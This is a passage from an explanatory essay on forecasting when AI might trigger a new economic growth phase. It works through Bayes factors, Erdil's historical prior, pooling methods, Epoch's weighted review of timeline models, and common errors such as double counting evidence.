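| 1 | 3.7% | 7.2% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 13% | 24% |
| 6 | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| 20 | 43% | 61% | 76% |
| 100 | 79% | 89% | 94% |

The same evidence can favor some transition dates more strongly than others. We might be twenty times as likely to see an industry double every year if a transition is five years away as if it is a century away, but only twice as likely if it is forty years away. The more complete method is to multiply each possible date's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that date, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

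If the evidence is almost equally probable whatever the date of the transition, this multiplication hardly changes the prior. Steady world growth, for example, is about as likely fifteen years before a transition as a hundred and fifty years before one, so observing it barely changes the relative probabilities of those dates.

Under this method, Erdil could agree that 2022 looked most like a time two to five doublings before a transition and still expect a longer wait. His prior gives 14% to the first two doublings, 16% to the next three and 71% to everything later. Suppose the evidence is three times as probable if the transition comes in the two-to-five range as if it comes at any other time. The chance of a transition in that range rises from 16% to 36%, but 54% of the probability still lies beyond it, and the median falls only from 10.9 doublings to about six. The chance of a transition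 within two doublings drops from 14% to 10%. If the evidence were ten times as probable for the two-to-five range, the median would be about four doublings.

### When the model may be wrong

Forecasters rarely have evidence with a known Bayes factor. More often they have a model that may be badly wrong, such as Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI would require.

Suppose a model predicts either that a transition will come within two doublings or that it will come later. A sound model has a 90% chance of predicting "soon" if the transition really is that near, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Its prediction of "soon" then has a Bayes factor of 18. An unsound model predicts "soon" half the time, whatever the truth. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is sound, the factor is

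(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.62 / 0.365 = 1.7

| Chance that the model is sound | Bayes factor | Chance of a transition within two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 14% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 21% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 90% | 9 | 59% |
| 100% | 18 | 74% |

To reach even odds, the forecaster has to be about 82% sure that the model is sound. A more precise model would not make up for lower confidence. If the chance of soundness were 30%, the factor could not exceed 1.9 even if a sound model never made a mistake, because most predictions of "soon" would still come from unsound models.

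A surprising prediction is also evidence against the model that produced it. Before seeing the prediction, the forecaster gave the model a 30% chance of being sound. A sound model would predict "soon" only about 17% of the time, because early transitions are improbable, while an unsound one would do so half the time. The prediction therefore lowers the chance that the model is sound to 12%.

Unsound models may predict "soon" more often than the half assumed here. If people mostly publish models with exciting results, the share could be 80%, and the factor at 30% soundness would drop from 1.7 to 1.4. Both the half and the 80% are guesses, and this kind of doubt was much of why Erdil stayed close to the prior in 2022.

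### How much should a thin prior count?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who commented on Erdil's essay, agreed that history alone gives only a weak reason to expect a transition within a hundred years. But he argued that because so little is known about the time between transitions, many observations about the present could easily outweigh the prior, and he believed such observations existed. Erdil judged that the evidence fell far short of a factor of 6.

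Barnett valued economic history more as support for the theory that population and technology drive each other's growth than as a record of waiting times. On that theory, AI that can replace human labour should make growth accelerate again. Erdil replied that the historical record hardly supported the theory, and that his own belief in the importance of population came mostly from elsewhere. He also thought that even if AI did restore fast growth, the result would be another phase lasting some number of doublings.

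The argument that a thin prior is easy to overwhelm holds for evidence from past cases, but not for direct evidence about the case being forecast. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, while Laplace's rule gives the other a 92% chance. The less a forecaster knows about a coin, the more its past tosses should change the forecast. But if somebody catches a blurred glimpse of the first toss as it lands, that glimpse has the same Bayes factor for both coins and moves both from 50% to the same new probability.

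Evidence about AI is mostly like the glimpse, because it concerns the next transition rather than the general rate of transitions. Two past cases give only a very uncertain estimate of the hazard, but the 14% already includes that uncertainty, so the evidence must still favor a transition by a factor of 6 to reach even odds.

Barnett has a better case if he doubts the model behind the 14%. The Pareto version of Erdil's model gives 5% for the same period, so the evidence would need a factor of about 20 to reach even odds. Measuring time in years of human life gives about 27% for the next 47 years, which lowers the required factor to less than 3. A forecaster might also put 80% of the weight on Erdil's model and 20% on a continuous acceleration with, say, a 60% chance of producing a transition within that time. The combined prior is then 23%, and the required factor is 3.4. But doubt can also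 raise the required factor. A 20% chance that no faster growth phase is possible would reduce the original 14% to 11% and require a factor of about 8.

A factor of 6 doesn't require very strong evidence either. An observation that occurs in 60% of cases when a transition is near and 10% of cases when it isn't would be enough, as would two independent observations with factors of 2.5 each. Erdil's warning applies more strongly to forecasts of a transition in the 2030s, which need a factor of about 26, than to forecasts for the middle of the century or a little later.

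### Applying the rule to 2026

By 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and the revenue of the leading AI companies was growing far faster than the world economy. How much this evidence should change the forecast depends on how often such progress would occur without a transition soon after. Nobody can measure that frequency, so the probabilities in the table illustrate a sceptical and a favourable reading of the evidence.

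| Time of the transition | Prior | Chance of the 2026 evidence, sceptical | Chance of the 2026 evidence, favourable | Posterior, sceptical | Posterior, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 2038 | 3.7% | 90% | 80% | 6% | 32% |
| About 2038 to 2073 | 9.9% | 60% | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| Later | 86% | 50% | 5% | 82% | 47% |

On the sceptical reading, booms like this one are a normal part of the industrial phase. The internet industry also doubled every year for a time, and people have often wrongly expected new machines to end human work. The Bayes factor is then only 1.4, which raises the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to about 18%. On the favourable reading, earlier booms produced tools for workers, whereas AI may be able to do the work itself and so restart the feedback loop between output and ideas. The factor is then about 7, which raises the chance to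 53%.

The two readings are nearly the same on what AI would look like shortly before a transition, but they differ on how often it would look like this anyway (50% on one reading, 5% on the other). Continued revenue growth would be better evidence on this point than more impressive demonstrations, which a sceptic may expect in any boom. Internet companies' revenue reached about 2% of world product before its growth slowed sharply. At one doubling a year, the revenue of the leading AI companies would reach that share in four to five years, and further doublings would be hard to explain on the sceptical reading.

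A forecaster who at first finds both readings equally plausible should not simply average 18% and 53% to get about 35%, because evidence that changes the forecast also changes the weight each reading should get. Davidson gives an example in which somebody secretly flips a coin to decide how a red button works. After heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and after tails it has a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the chance that the coin landed heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

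Anyone who keeps the weights fixed as evidence comes in ends up with contradictory probabilities. Suppose Alex gives equal weight to a theory that each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound and a theory that the button never works. He then believes there is a 50% chance that it will never make a sound. But if he keeps the weights fixed after each silent press, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of a sound in the first three presses alone.

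The same correction applies to the two readings of AI. The evidence had a probability of 52% on the sceptical reading and 9% on the favourable one, which treats the evidence as extraordinary and therefore improbable. Observing it raises the weight on the sceptical reading from 50% to 85%, and the combined chance of a transition within two doublings is about 23%. This adjustment works only if both readings describe the evidence in the same detail, because "a fast-growing industry" is much more probable than "a fast-growing industry whose products can write software", whether or not a transition follows.

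### Transitions with other causes

The forecasts so far do not distinguish transitions caused by AI from those with other causes. If several technologies could each independently start a new phase, the total hazard of a transition is the sum of their individual hazards.

Erdil gives a 65% probability that AI would be the cause if a transition happened in the next century or so. Splitting his average hazard of 7.6% per doubling in that proportion gives 4.9% for AI and 2.7% for everything else. If a forecaster then became certain that AI could not start a new phase, removing its share would reduce the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 5%. If AI's hazard were instead half as large, the chance would be about 9%.

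Even that 5% may be too low. Erdil's hazard comes from transitions that nobody saw coming. Somebody in 1400 who correctly ruled out the most promising technology of the day would have learned almost nothing about when industry would arrive. Ruling out AI might likewise leave much of the original hazard and assign more of it to technologies that nobody has thought of. If so, the forecast without AI should be between 5% and 14%.

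Other causes add much less to the probability of a transition when AI already looks likely to cause one. If AI has a 50% chance of causing one within two doublings and other causes have a 5% chance, the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or about 53%.

Other causes also weaken evidence about AI, because striking progress in AI is to be expected before some transitions and not before others. Suppose such progress has an 80% chance of appearing if AI is about to cause a transition, and a 5% chance otherwise. Comparing only these two cases gives a factor of 16. But if AI is the cause of only 65% of near transitions, the factor for a transition of any kind is

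(0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.05) / 0.05 = 10.8

The evidence also changes the likely cause. If a transition is near, the chance that AI will be responsible rises from 65% to 97%.

### Regression and averaging

A forecaster applying Kahneman and Tversky's rule for book sales here would start from Erdil's median of 10.9 doublings and move part of the way towards a detailed forecast of, say, two doublings. The index of predictability is the fraction of the distance to move. With an index of 0.3, the corrected forecast is 8.2 doublings, and with 0.6, as in their publishing example, it is 5.6 doublings, or about 130 years.

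This compromise makes sense for books, since many books have middling sales. It makes less sense if AI will either transform the economy within a few decades or turn out to be another ordinary invention. A forecaster who believes this has no particular reason to expect a transition in 130 years. Multiplying odds gives each possibility a probability, whereas the regression rule gives only one date.

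Averaging the probabilities avoids that problem, but the result depends on the type of average. A linear pool is the ordinary weighted average. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales them, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.4%, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for their ten conditions, and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool 6%. The logarithmic pool is lower because it gives much more influence to the first forecaster's near-certainty that the event won't happen, and so preserves less of the chance that the second forecaster is right.

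Either average of two probabilities lies between them, so averaging can be a serious mistake when the forecasts rest on independent evidence. Suppose two analysts start from Erdil's 14%, study entirely separate evidence, and each find that it multiplies the odds by 6. Both now give 49%, so their average is also 49%. But the combined evidence multiplies the odds by 36, which justifies a probability of 85%. If the analysts had studied the same evidence, 49% would be right.

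A base rate is a poor candidate for averaging with a detailed forecast because it deliberately leaves out the evidence about particular technologies, so the two aren't rival opinions about the same evidence. If the detailed forecast already includes a sensible prior, averaging counts the history twice. If it has no prior, it shows only how well each date fits the evidence, and the forecaster should instead multiply each date's base-rate probability by that fit.

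Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. This allows for uncertainty about which model is right but assumes that exactly one of them is. In the discussion of *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a commenter summarises a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues, which found that the method often did worse in tests than cruder ways of combining models.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and one model gives it a 20% chance while another gives it 80%. If it happens in 55 of 100 trials, model averaging gives the second model about a million times the weight of the first, even though an equal mixture of the two would give the correct 50%. Monteith and colleagues address this with Bayesian model combination, which assigns probabilities to mixtures of models as well as to single models, and which beat the other methods in their tests. A mixture could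 also work best for forecasting economic transitions, since the size of the economy and the progress of a particular technology may both matter. But the method needs many outcomes to learn the best mixture, and two transitions are far too few.

### Epoch's weights

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, set out to combine ten forecasts. Five came from explicit models, including Erdil's and Davidson's, and five from the judgment of individuals or groups. Eight staff members at Epoch AI weighted each model by how likely they thought it was that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate.

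The last column of the table, which is not in the review, gives the Bayes factor that would raise the 8% from Erdil's model to each of the other figures for 2050.

| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% | 78% | 10 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% | 20% | 1.4 |
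| Erdil's phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% | 21% | 1 |
| Count of insights still needed for AI | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% | 15% | 1 |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% | 88% | 3.8 |
| Weighted average | – | – | 27% | 54% | 4.3 |

The pooled median is 2089. Wynroe and colleagues chose a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. The overall probability is an average of the models' forecasts, each weighted by the chance that its assumptions are right. The pool follows the same reasoning as Bayesian model averaging and shares its weakness. Because the weights add up to one, it assigns no probability to all five models being wrong.

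Most of the pooled probability for 2050 comes from Cotra's model, so the result depends heavily on how much people trust it. Applied to the figures in the table, one staff member's weight of 0.83 for the model implies about a 41% chance by 2050, while another's weight of 0.14 implies 16%. According to the review, the combined dates are sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the pooling method.

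The review combines the five judgment-based forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, reasoning that the forecasters had already accounted for everything they knew. This gives a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045, more than four decades before the models' median. Moving from Erdil's 8% to 57% takes a Bayes factor of about 15. The review suggests that most of these forecasters relied on recent progress in AI and gave little weight to outside views.

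The weights date from January 2023. They should change with the evidence, according to Davidson's argument about the red button, but the absence of transformative AI so far changes them very little, because the chance of its arriving by 2030 was only 8% even in Cotra's model. A large change would require evidence about the models' assumptions, such as the cost of computation or how fast companies adopt AI.

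### Errors in combining evidence

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 3 raises the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 32%, but counting it twice multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the chance to 59%. A forecaster can make this mistake by updating on AI's test results and then on the opinions of experts who have seen the same results. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and prediction markets often shift quickly after major model releases. Much of that change therefore reflects evidence the forecaster may already have counted.

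An expert's date can also contain little information. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future no matter when they are asked. If experts would say "in about twenty years" in almost any decade, that answer has a Bayes factor close to 1. The recent move towards earlier dates is more informative than the dates themselves, provided the forecaster has not already counted the progress that prompted it as evidence.

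A forecaster can just as easily count historical evidence twice. Erdil's prior already includes ten doublings of industrial growth without a transition, so lowering the forecast again because growth has been steady for two centuries uses the same fact again. Double counting with Barnett's approach could instead push the forecast too high. If the transitions to farming and industry set the base rate, a forecaster can't also treat them as fresh evidence for a theory of accelerating growth and multiply the two results.

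Several arguments may also depend on one assumption. Two arguments for cheap, early AI might both assume that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose this figure has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each argument has a 90% chance of pointing to an early transition when one is coming and a 10% chance when one isn't. If it is wrong, there is a 50% chance that both arguments point to an early transition and a 50% chance that neither does. One argument alone then has a factor of 2.3. Treating the second as independent would raise the factor to 5.4, but the correct value is 2.6, because both arguments fail if the figure is wrong.

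Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they regard agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. If the three sources were independent and each doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability from 14% to 56%. If all three were responding to the same new language models, together they would only double the odds, and the probability would be 24%.

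Forecasters also confuse the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, but a forecast still has to allow for the delay.

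Epoch's review combines forecasts of different events, though it warns readers about the differences. The forecasting team Samotsvety predicted a machine that could pass a demanding conversation test, another forecast is for the simulation of a human brain, and Erdil's model predicts a change in economic growth. The review's figures for Erdil's model are very close to those his formula gives for a transition from *any* cause, without the 35% reduction for causes other than AI. That may be reasonable for AGI, since Erdil expected a transition with another cause to produce AGI soon afterwards, but the figures are too high for transformative AI, which has to cause the transition itself.

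A forecast of faster growth isn't always a forecast of a transition. Erdil gave about a 15% chance that average world growth would exceed 6% a year without a transition, through major economic reforms or a boom across the poorer countries. He gave a chance of 1% or less that it would exceed 10% without one. Evidence that world growth could double is therefore weaker evidence of a new phase than it may appear, and a forecaster should choose the growth threshold before estimating the Bayes factor.
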